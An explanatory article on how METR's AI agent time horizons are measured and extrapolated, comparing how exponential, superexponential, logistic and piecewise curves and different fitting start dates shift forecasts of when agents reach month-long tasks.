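# How the choice of curve and fitting window changes forecasts of AI agent time horizons

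## How measured time horizons become a predicted date

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes to complete it, that the system completes with a given probability, by convention 50%. A system with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 for AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps using software tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the time horizons of leading systems had grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

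Many people have since extended that growth to estimate when agents will complete tasks that take a person a month. Their dates differ by years, even when they start from the same measurements. Forecasters still have to decide which curve to fit to METR's data, which points to include, and how many hours count as a month.

### From task attempts to a time horizon

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, 2026). The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script from four file names. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour.

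To measure how long each task takes humans, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If there is no usable human run, as is usually the case for the longest tasks, a researcher estimates the time. The AI agent then attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

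From these passes and fails METR fits a success curve for each AI system, which gives its chance of success against task length. The curve is logistic. With t for the human time of a task, it can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fit estimates two numbers, h and β. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length t at which the chance of success is one half. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an AI system with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a sixteen-hour task. If β were 2 and h were still 4 hours, the chance on the one-hour task would be 94%. Many tasks belong to families of similar problems. To keep large families from dominating the fit, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family.

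The same curve gives horizons at other probabilities. The 80% time horizon, for instance, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The term "time horizon" misleads people in several ways. It refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish a task much faster than a person does. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with METR's current measurements, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on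 the rest. A long task must also be one coherent piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the limits of the method, puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software.

METR also warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured on these 228 tasks. In November 2026 it published a broader set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

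### From time horizons to a trend

METR next plots the time horizon of each leading AI system against its release date, the day on which the developer announced it, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon by ordinary least squares:

log₂(time horizon) = a + b × release date

This line is the trend. Equal steps up a logarithmic axis multiply the value by the same factor, so a straight line on that axis means exponential growth.

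Release dates enter the procedure only at this step, because the success curve depends on task lengths and the record of passes and fails. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, adds that the calculation separates completely by AI system, so one system's h and β do not depend on any other system.

A forecaster can therefore replace METR's straight line with another curve without changing any of the measured time horizons, which is why rival trends are so often fitted to the same points. Changing the measurements, however, also changes the trend. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, the estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. This made growth since 2023 look faster, although no AI system had changed.

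METR estimates the horizons first, and the least-squares line then gives each one equal weight, whether the estimate rests on dozens of tasks of about the right length or only a handful. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that estimating in stages loses information, and suggest that fitting everything together could make better use of the data.

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, and its inverse, 1/b, is the doubling time. If horizons rise from one hour to eight hours in a year, they have doubled three times, and the doubling time is four months. Only an exponential trend has a constant doubling time. METR's published doubling times for version 1.1 range from 89 to 196 days, depending on the start date, which is the release date of the earliest AI system in the fit.

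### From the trend to an arrival date

The threshold is the time horizon whose date the forecaster wants, and the arrival date is the date on which the trend reaches it. Suppose that the latest AI system has a horizon H₀, that it came out on date t₀, and that the doubling time is T. One doubling time later the horizon is 2H₀, after two it is 4H₀, and in general

H(t) = H₀ × 2^((t − t₀) / T)

Put the threshold in place of H(t), divide by H₀, take the logarithm to base 2 of both sides, and solve for t:

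arrival date = date of the last point + doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the months remaining. For example, if the last point is a horizon of 10 hours on 1 January 2026, a threshold of 160 hours is 16 times higher, or four doublings away. With a doubling time of four months, those doublings take 16 months, so the predicted arrival date is 1 May 2027.

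The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the horizon expected on a given date. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes such a calculation from January 2026. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so plain extrapolation gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year.

The "current horizon" in the formula can be either the last measured system's horizon or the fitted line's value on that system's date. The two differ whenever the system lies off the line. If the system's horizon is twice the line's value, starting from the system makes the predicted date for every later threshold one doubling time earlier.

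An error in the starting horizon still has a small effect on the predicted date compared with an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of 167 hours is eight doublings away, which takes about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would delay the arrival date by one doubling time, or 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. The gap widens for more distant thresholds, because an error in the doubling time recurs at every doubling while an error in the starting horizon counts once.

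This asymmetry helps METR, because the doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for error in the human task times changed doubling times by less than 10% but the horizons by much more. An error in the horizon counts only once, but it can still be large. Cotra cites a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a span of 3.6 doublings.

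### How long is a month?

Long-range forecasts usually use a horizon of one month as their threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task would surpass humans at work such as writing large software applications and founding companies. They also reasoned that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, so an AI system with that horizon might be able to learn the background of a job as a new employee does.

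A one-month time horizon is defined as 167 hours, which is a working year of 2,000 hours divided by twelve. Using the roughly 730 hours in a calendar month instead would raise the threshold by a factor of 4.4, or 2.1 doublings. That would delay the predicted date by eight and a half months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and by about fifteen months if it doubles every seven.

A month in METR's data should be read as a working month of 167 hours, because the human times in the suite are hours of actual work. A task of 730 hours, the length of a calendar month, would take a full-time employee more than four months. The two units are easy to confuse because 167 hours is also within an hour of one calendar week, so the same point on a chart could be labeled either "one month" or "one week".

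The required success rate matters about as much. The table uses the same last point as before, a 50% horizon of 10 hours on 1 January 2026, and the same four-month doubling time. Its last row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and doubles at the same pace, which is roughly what Kwa and colleagues found.

| Meaning of "a one-month horizon" | Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings | Arrival date |
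|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 10 hours | 167 hours | 4.1 | May 2027 |
| Calendar month, 50% success | 10 hours | 730 hours | 6.2 | January 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | 2 hours | 167 hours | 6.4 | February 2028 |

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's paid professionals don't know the project behind each task. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better. A task that takes an established employee a month could therefore be well beyond a measured horizon of 167 hours. How far beyond is hard to judge, because the comparison covered only a few issues, most of which took the maintainers 20 minutes or less, and newcomers presumably spend a smaller share of a month than of an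 afternoon finding their way around.

### The shape of the trend, and two sorts of doubt

Everything so far takes the doubling time as constant. That is an assumption about the functional form, the mathematical shape of the trend, and forecasters have used four families of shape:

- An exponential trend keeps the same doubling time throughout and is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
- A superexponential trend has a doubling time that shrinks, so the line bends upwards.
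- A piecewise trend joins two or more exponential segments at break dates, each segment with its own doubling time.
- A saturating trend is S-shaped: it starts out almost exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, and a threshold above the ceiling has no arrival date at all.

For any of these curves, the arrival date is when the curve crosses the threshold. The formula above gives that date for an exponential trend. It also works for a piecewise trend if the forecaster uses the doubling time of the latest segment and no further break follows.

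Kwa and colleagues chose the exponential because it fitted closely with only two parameters. They had just 12 leading systems to fit and thought a more flexible curve would be more likely to follow noise than to predict well. That is a sensible reason to fit an exponential to past data, but a weaker reason to be confident about when the curve will cross a distant threshold.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers that define a trend, assuming its functional form is correct. For an exponential trend, these numbers are its height and doubling time. To estimate this uncertainty, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise, for example by resampling the tasks or the AI systems, and recorded when each resulting line reached a time horizon of 167 hours. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide.

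Model uncertainty is doubt about the functional form. Resampling cannot reveal it when it fits a straight line to every resampled data set. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their own interval leaves out future changes in the trend and the question of whether the tasks resemble real work, and they attribute most of their uncertainty to those two things. An interval two years wide is thus the spread of dates assuming that growth stays exponential.

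Whether uncertainty is about the curve's shape or about a parameter's value depends partly on how the forecaster writes the curve. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, has a parameter for the amount of bend, and as that parameter approaches zero the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. A forecaster who uses this wider family estimates the amount of bend instead of choosing between two shapes, though the estimate may be no easier to make. Kwa gives the example of the AI Futures timelines model, in which one parameter controls how superexponential the growth of time horizons will be. He notes that there is little data on its value, and that changing it can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

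## Why curves that agree on the past disagree on the future

On a logarithmic scale, any smooth trend looks much like a straight line over the measured time horizons. The small differences between the curves grow with every doubling between the last data point and the threshold.

### The curves as formulas

The curves are easiest to compare by counting doublings. Let n(t) be the number of times the horizon has doubled t months after the last data point, so that

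H(t) = H₀ × 2^n(t)

where H₀ is the trend's value at that point. A trend reaches a threshold when n(t) equals log₂(threshold / H₀). Every trend that starts from H₀ therefore needs the same number of doublings, and the functional form determines how long they take.

Most of the forms in the table below appear in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares curves for four measures of AI progress. The "shrinking doublings" form comes from Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI development. *Timelines Forecast* considered a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

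| Trend | Doublings after t months, n(t) | Bend at t = 0 | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (linear on a log scale) | t / T | 0 | 2 |
| Quadratic | b × t + c × t² | 2c / b | 3 |
| Power law | b × ((t + s)^p − s^p) | (p − 1) / s | 4 |
| Double exponential | A × (e^(ct) − 1) | c | 3 |
| Hyperbolic on a log scale | B / (E − t) − B / E | 2 / E | 3 |
| Shrinking doublings | ln(1 − αt/T) / ln(1 − α) | α / T | 3 |
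| Piecewise, with a break at time d | t / T₁ before the break, d / T₁ + (t − d) / T₂ after it | 0 except at the break | 4 |
| Logistic with ceiling K | log₂(K / (H₀ + (K − H₀) × 2^(−t/T))) | −(ln 2 / T) × (H₀ / K) | 3 |

T is a doubling time, E is the date on which the hyperbola goes to infinity, and α is the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The bend is the proportional rate at which the number of doublings per month is changing at the last data point, so a bend of 0.025 means that number is rising by 2.5% a month. The last column includes H₀, which a forecaster has to estimate for every form.

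The formula for shrinking doublings follows from adding up their lengths. The first takes T months, the next takes T × (1 − α), the one after that T × (1 − α)², and so on. This is a geometric series, so n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)^n) / α

months, and solving for n gives the expression in the table. A negative α makes each doubling longer than the last, which gives a subexponential trend.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the logistic curve by subtracting from exponential growth a term that starts very small and eventually dominates. For time horizons, the growth rate is the exponential's rate multiplied by (1 − H/K), where H is the horizon and K is its ceiling, so growth is almost exponential while the horizon is far below the ceiling. A forecaster can also put the ceiling on the logarithm of the horizon, by making n(t) an S-curve. Growth then slows over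 many doublings instead of mostly in the last two or three.

### Why the past looks exponential under all of them

Near the last data point, every smooth curve in the table has a series expansion of the same kind:

n(t) = g × t × (1 + k × t / 2 + …)

Here g is the current pace in doublings per month, k is the bend, and the dots stand for terms in higher powers of t. The first term, g × t, is an exponential trend with doubling time 1/g. A quadratic, a power law and an exponential differ only in the later terms, which stay small as long as k × t is small. With T = 4 months and α = 10%, the bend is 0.025 per month, and the bend term adds 5% to the doublings expected over the next four months and 15% to those over the next year.

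A logistic trend is below the exponential it started on by exactly the fraction H/K, where H is the trend's horizon at that moment and K is its ceiling. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon would be 1.2% below that exponential if the ceiling were 1,000 hours, 6% below if it were 200 hours, and 25% below if it were 48 hours. Even the 25% gap is small next to the twelvefold interval around the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests. Kwa and colleagues point out that an easy or hard selection of tasks moves every system's horizon in the same direction, so the slope of the trend is known better than its level.

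A high R² doesn't show which curve is right. R² is the share of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons that the fitted line accounts for, and Kwa and colleagues report at least 0.96 for their exponential. If horizons had followed the shrinking-doublings curve exactly, with α = 10%, T = 4 months and no measurement error, a straight line through evenly spaced points from its last two years would have an R² of 0.996. Over the last six years, roughly the span of the METR data, the doubling time would have fallen from nearly 12 months to just over four, but a straight line would still have an R² of 0.98. With an R² of 0.96, the real data have more than enough unexplained variation to obscure a bend of that size.

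R² does little to distinguish between curves here, because almost any rising line scores well on horizons that grow from seconds to hours. Better tests are whether the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, and how well each curve predicts AI systems released after the period used to fit it. Epoch AI used the second kind of test and found several superexponential curves that predicted METR's horizons well, but it still could not determine a precise growth rate.

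A piecewise trend whose break is still in the future is a more extreme case. It matches an exponential at every past date, so no test on past horizons can tell the two apart.

### Why Kwa and colleagues kept the exponential

Kwa and colleagues at METR also tried fitting a hyperbola, and a straight line to the horizon itself rather than its logarithm, but both fitted poorly. They left out more flexible curves because they had only 12 AI systems to fit and were concerned about overfitting.

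They also gave a reason specific to each form. A double exponential includes the exponential as a limiting case, so it can always fit the data at least as well, and a slightly better fit is little evidence of a real bend. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, and with no sign of levelling off, they considered it "essentially impossible" to predict when a plateau would come, if it came at all. They also mentioned random growth models that can run to infinity, which the economist David Roodman had applied to the history of the world economy. These models often produce very wide forecasts. Kwa and colleagues accepted that such forecasts may be appropriate over long periods, but they chose to discuss in words what could cause the trend to change and leave the modelling to others.

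Leaving the bend out of a curve sets it to exactly zero, which also keeps uncertainty about the bend out of the forecast. The worry about overfitting is still well founded in general. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long review of the field, describes simple methods as robust and less prone to overfitting than complex ones. With a dozen points, a four-parameter power law has one parameter for every three AI systems.

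Kwa and colleagues did not expect the bend to stay at zero either. They thought limits on computing power would slow the growth of horizons somewhat. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon. Their exponential summarises the record up to 2025, and they present its extension as a naive extrapolation.

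### One starting point, many dates

To see how much the choice matters, suppose the horizon is 12 hours on 1 February 2026 and doubles every four months. That doubling time is slightly shorter than METR's figure of 131 days for the period since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 131-day figure rather than the 196 days for 2019 to 2025, on the grounds that it better reflects the period in which people have used leading AI systems for research.

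The nearer threshold is one working month (167 hours), which is 3.8 doublings away. The farther one is 125 years, which *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* links to the automated coder in the AI Futures model. At 2,000 working hours per year, that is 250,000 hours, or 14.3 doublings away.

The five superexponential curves in the table have the same pace and the same bend on 1 February 2026, because the constants of four of them are chosen to match the shrinking-doublings curve with α = 10%. In all five, the first doubling takes four months, give or take a day. The logistic curves have a doubling time of four months when the time horizon is far below the ceiling.

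| Trend | Months to 167 hours | Months to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15.2 (May 2027) | 57.4 (November 2030) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 13.2 (March 2027) | 31.2 (September 2028) |
| Hyperbolic on a log scale | 13.3 (March 2027) | 34.4 (December 2028) |
| Double exponential | 13.5 (March 2027) | 36.8 (February 2029) |
| Quadratic | 13.7 (March 2027) | 40.2 (June 2029) |
| Power law, p = 1.5 | 13.8 (March 2027) | 42.6 (August 2029) |
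| Each doubling 10% longer | 17.5 (July 2027) | 117.0 (November 2035) |
| Piecewise, doubling time of 7 months from August 2026 | 22.1 (December 2027) | 95.9 (January 2034) |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 hours | 16.2 (June 2027) | never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 200 hours | 25.2 (March 2028) | never |
| Logistic, ceiling of 48 hours | never | never |

The five superexponential curves forecast that time horizons will reach one month on dates within three weeks of each other, and all five dates are within about two months of the exponential's. The choice of curve therefore matters little for that forecast. For a horizon of 125 years, the five dates span 11 months and are 15 to 26 months earlier than the exponential's.

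The series expansion explains why the gap grows so quickly. Solving it for the time needed to complete n doublings gives, to a first approximation,

t ≈ (n / g) × (1 − k × n / (2g))

The part of the forecast that depends on the curve's bend is proportional to n², where n is the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. The farther threshold is 3.8 times as many doublings away as the nearer one, so this part is about 14 times as large. The gap between the exponential and the curve with shrinking doubling times grows by a similar factor of 13, from 2 months to 26.

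More data would only slowly help tell the curves apart. After a year, the exponential would reach 96 hours and the five superexponential curves would reach between 113 and 125 hours. A single new measurement with an interval as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could not distinguish them, but several consistent measurements might.

### Curves that reach infinity on a fixed date

If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into T / α months, or 40 months in the example. Unlike the exponential, the shrinking-doublings curve therefore passes every threshold, however high, before June 2029. Its forecasts also depend far less on the starting horizon than the exponential's do. Lowering that horizon from 12 hours to 12 seconds would delay reaching 125 years by 47 months on the exponential but by only six months on the shrinking-doublings curve.

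A superexponential trend has such an end date only if its doubling times add up to a finite total. The shrinking-doublings curve meets this condition. The doubling times of a double exponential eventually fall in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series with no finite sum, so the horizon rises very fast without ever becoming infinite. Ord proves the general result for the growth of AI capabilities. Models of this growth often assume that capability A grows at a rate proportional to A^r. Growth is then exponential when r = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time for any r above 1, so this rule can't produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no end date. A rate proportional to A × log(A) can. If A is the time horizon, shrinking each doubling time by 10% is the same as setting r to about 1.15.

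A curve that reaches infinity can still be useful. Ord doubts that anyone working on such models believes the quantity will really become infinite, and argues that a model can fit well over a limited range and then fail. The curve reaches a one-month horizon in March 2027, more than two years before it reaches infinity. It reaches 125 years only nine months before infinity, when each doubling takes about four weeks. Ord's analysis gives a reason to doubt the curve in that final stretch. When AI systems improve their successors, growth can run to infinity only if the time each cycle of improvement takes keeps falling towards zero. Once developers can no longer shorten the cycle, a superexponential period would probably end.

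### Arguments about the size of the bend

Past horizons are weak evidence of how the curve bends, so forecasters also consider what long tasks require. Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less AI progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, because reasoning over long periods generalises from shorter tasks to longer ones. They also cite the faster growth since 2024, but note that few data points support it. Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% probability and Jurkovic 40%, before counting any speed-up from AI doing AI research. Each gave 10% to a subexponential trend, in which every doubling takes 10% longer than the one before.

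Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly argues that, in software engineering work whose results are easy to check, an AI system that can notice its mistakes and recover from them can keep going for as long as the task requires. Past some level of this ability, it argues, each doubling of the horizon is easier than the one before. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by defining an artificial general intelligence as a system that can do every task human experts can do, with at least a given success rate. Such a system would have an infinite horizon at that success rate, so the long-run trend must bend upwards before one arrives.

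Lifland and Jurkovic are less sure about infinite horizons. METR scores AI systems on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people. As long as the success rate keeps falling with task length, the 50% horizon stays finite, even for a system that beats every human at every length. The horizon could still become extremely long. They regard this as some support for superexponential growth, though not necessarily at the lengths that matter for their forecast.

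These arguments are about which way the curve bends, and none of them shows that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last. The percentage matters a great deal for distant thresholds. In the example, the 125-year date would be 42 months away if each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, and 24 months away if each were 15% shorter. The one-month date would move only from 14 to 12 months away.

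### When a ceiling matters

A ceiling affects the arrival date in a different way from a bend, because what counts is the distance between the threshold and the ceiling. Compared with an exponential, a logistic trend delays the date by

T × log₂((K − H₀) / (K − threshold))

months. While the threshold is no more than half the ceiling, the delay is less than one doubling time. A ceiling of 1,000 hours therefore costs a one-month forecast only one month. With a ceiling of 200 hours the delay is ten months, and with one of 170 hours it is 23 months, which puts the arrival date more than three years away. If the ceiling is 166 hours, the trend never reaches the threshold.

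The meaning of "doubling every four months" also matters more when the ceiling is close. In the table, four months is the doubling time well below the ceiling, so a trend with a 200-hour ceiling has already slowed a little by the time it reaches 12 hours. If four months is the doubling time at 12 hours, that trend reaches 167 hours in 23.7 months instead of 25.2. With a 48-hour ceiling, an early doubling time of four months would have lengthened to 5.3 months by 12 hours, which might be visible in a long enough run of AI systems. With a 1,000-hour ceiling, the slowdown at 12 hours would be far too small to detect. That ceiling barely changes a forecast of one-month horizons, but it rules out a 125-year horizon.

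## Choosing where the fit starts, and fits with a break

Before estimating the height and slope of an exponential trend, a forecaster has to choose the fit's start date. This date does not appear in the formula for the arrival date, but it strongly affects the doubling time used in that formula. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three start dates, on its original suite of 170 tasks (version 1.0) and on the enlarged suite (version 1.1). The last column of the table gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours at each doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. A dash marks fits for which METR gave no interval.

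| Start date | Task suite | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Arrival of 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.0 | 196 days | 162–223 | February 2028 |
| 2019 | 1.0 up to 2022, then 1.1 | 196 days | – | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 1.0 | 165 days | 129–211 | October 2027 |
| 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 107–161 | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 1.0 | 109 days | – | March 2027 |
| 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | – | January 2027 |

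With the newer measurements, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the forecast date for a one-month horizon forward by more than 13 months. Bending the curve moved the same date by only about two months, so the start date matters more than the choice of curve for a threshold this near. For the distant threshold of 125 working years, doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days give forecast dates of July 2029, March 2031 and October 2033.

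METR's published intervals don't reflect the choice of start date, because METR keeps that date fixed when it resamples the data. Its interval for the fit since 2023, 107 to 161 days, excludes both the 89-day and the 196-day doubling times. The gap between forecasts may be even wider, because a forecaster who trusts the long-run trend could start from the fitted line instead of from Opus 4.6. The line passes below Opus 4.6, so the forecast date would be later than February 2028.

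These arrival dates also mix figures from before and after a correction. On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the success curves from taking extreme values. The doubling times used here date from January, while Cotra quoted the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 two days after the fix. The mismatch seems to make little difference. Dror Poleg's *The Task Horizon* gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023, taken from a METR results file that runs to April 2026 and so presumably includes the correction. Using them would make the long-window arrival date a month earlier and the date from the fit since 2023 a week earlier.

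### The kink in 2024

On a logarithmic plot, METR's time horizons rise more steeply from 2024. The horizon doubled about seven times in the 63 months between GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) and GPT-4o (about 5 minutes, May 2024), or about once every nine months. It barely grew between March and November 2023, when two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on version 1.1 of the suite. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, November 2025), it doubled six times in 18 months, or once every three months.

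The flat stretch in 2023 helps explain why the doubling time drops from 131 to 89 days when the start of the fit moves from 2023 to 2024. The earlier fit includes the flat stretch, and the later fit begins just after it, at a low point. If the flat stretch was an accident of release schedules or measurement error, some of the growth that followed was catching up, and the 89-day figure overstates the pace that developers can sustain.

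Kwa and colleagues had noticed the change in 2025. OpenAI's o3 was so far above their long-run trend that, if the trend still held, a gap that large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. Fitting only systems from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days, compared with 207 for the full period. The doubling time was even shorter, around 70 days, on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming problems from open-source projects. However, the time estimates there assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues suspected that this understates how long newcomers take on the easier problems, which would make growth look too fast.

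A kink could also arise because difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with statistical models that allow for this. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading systems crossed this easy range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly when growth sped up.

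The coincidence explains little of the kink, and Nguyen and Fithian do not make the connection themselves. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that the resulting horizons almost exactly match their own estimates of each system's ability, which they had rescaled but not converted into minutes. A kink in METR's horizons is therefore mostly a kink in estimated ability. Growth also stayed fast after systems had left the easy range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a one-hour horizon in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon a year later, a doubling about every 97 days.

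### Fitting a line with a break

A piecewise trend represents the kink directly. With x for the release date and d for the break date, the usual form is

log₂(time horizon) = a + b × x + c × max(0, x − d)

The last term is zero until the break and then grows steadily, so the two segments meet at d. The pace is b doublings per unit of time before the break and b + c after it. For a given d, this is an ordinary least-squares fit with one extra variable. To estimate d as well, the forecaster tries many candidate dates, fits a, b and c for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared distances between the points and the line. Forecasters normally leave out candidates close to either end of the data, because a segment with only two or three systems can fit almost any pattern.

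METR's fit since 2024 is in effect a simpler version of this method. It places the break at the start of 2024 and fits only the later segment, without requiring it to meet the earlier one. The later line can therefore start lower and climb more steeply than a joined line could. An estimated break date is also imprecise, because there are no data between releases. With a handful of frontier systems a year, the best-fitting date could easily be several months off.

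### What the search does to the error bars

Standard formulas for the uncertainty of a slope assume that the forecaster knew d in advance, so they give intervals that are too narrow if the forecaster found d by searching.

Any set of noisy points has some date at which a bend looks largest, even if the true trend is straight. If a test for a bend at one given date gives a false alarm 5% of the time, running five independent tests and keeping the most striking result raises the chance of a false alarm to 23%. Trying fifty break dates also raises that chance, but by less than fifty independent tests would, because neighbouring dates share most of their data. Searching for the break date also tends to overstate the change in pace, because it favours dates at which noise exaggerates the bend.

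Simulation can correct for this. The forecaster generates many artificial sets of horizons from a straight line with realistic scatter, runs the whole search on each, and counts how often the best break improves the fit as much as it did in the real data. To put an interval around the recent doubling time, the forecaster has to repeat the search on every resampled data set, so that the break date varies along with the slopes.

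Choosing a start date by eye creates the same problem without any visible search. People began to quote doubling times since 2024 because growth looked faster from then on. Systems released after Kwa and colleagues remarked on the speed-up offer a fairer check, because they could not have influenced the choice. The time horizon doubled 2.6 times in a little under ten months between o3 (121 minutes, April 2025) and Opus 4.6, or about once every 115 days. That is much faster than the long-run pace but slower than one doubling every 89 days. The figure is rough because it depends on only two systems, and o3 had attracted attention because its horizon was high.

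### How much old data to keep

An early start date can bias the estimate by including data from a period when the pace may have been different. With a late start date, a few unusual systems can tilt the line. For example, if five frontier systems come out each year, evenly spaced, and their horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the standard error of the slope is about 3% of its value over seven years at the long-run pace of 1.9 doublings a year. It is about 8% over two years at the recent pace of 4.1 doublings a year, and about 23% over one year at that same pace.

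The bias depends on where the break falls within the window. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced points has a slope equal to a weighted average of the pace at each date, and dates in the middle of the window get the most weight. If a fraction f of the window comes before the break, the old pace gets a weight of

3f² − 2f³

When a fifth of the window predates the break, the old pace gets a weight of only 10%, and including the older data cuts the standard error by more than a quarter. So keeping a little old data is usually worthwhile. In a window from 2019 to the end of 2025 with a break at the start of 2024, the old pace gets a weight of about 80%. If the break is real, the 196-day figure mostly reflects the pace before 2024.

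In this example, an 8% error in the recent doubling time would move the forecast date for a one-month time horizon by less than four weeks. So two years of data are enough to measure the recent pace fairly well, though not to show that it will last. Fits that begin within the past year are much less reliable.

Some forecasters may prefer to give older systems gradually less weight. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but they then have to choose how fast the weight falls with age, and that choice has much the same effect as the choice of start date.

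### Breaks in capability indices

Like time horizons, the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI has a break in 2024. The index combines scores from many benchmarks and doesn't use human task times. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight segments to the best score at each date. After the break in April 2024, the best score rises about 90% faster, at roughly 15 points a year.

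The date agrees well with the kink in METR's horizons. Because the index draws on many other tests, this is good evidence that the kink is more than a quirk of METR's tasks. The evidence is not fully independent, because both series follow much the same AI systems and any lull in releases affects both. Epoch AI's chart *METR Time Horizons* adds no further evidence, because it takes its values directly from METR. The size of the speed-up is harder to compare. Horizons went from doubling every nine months to doubling every three, a threefold change, whereas the index sped up by a factor of 1.9. Those factors should match only if a point on the index always corresponds to the same number of doublings of the time horizon.

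A second break may have followed in October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic's systems, including unreleased ones, on Anthropic's own version of the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like an acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

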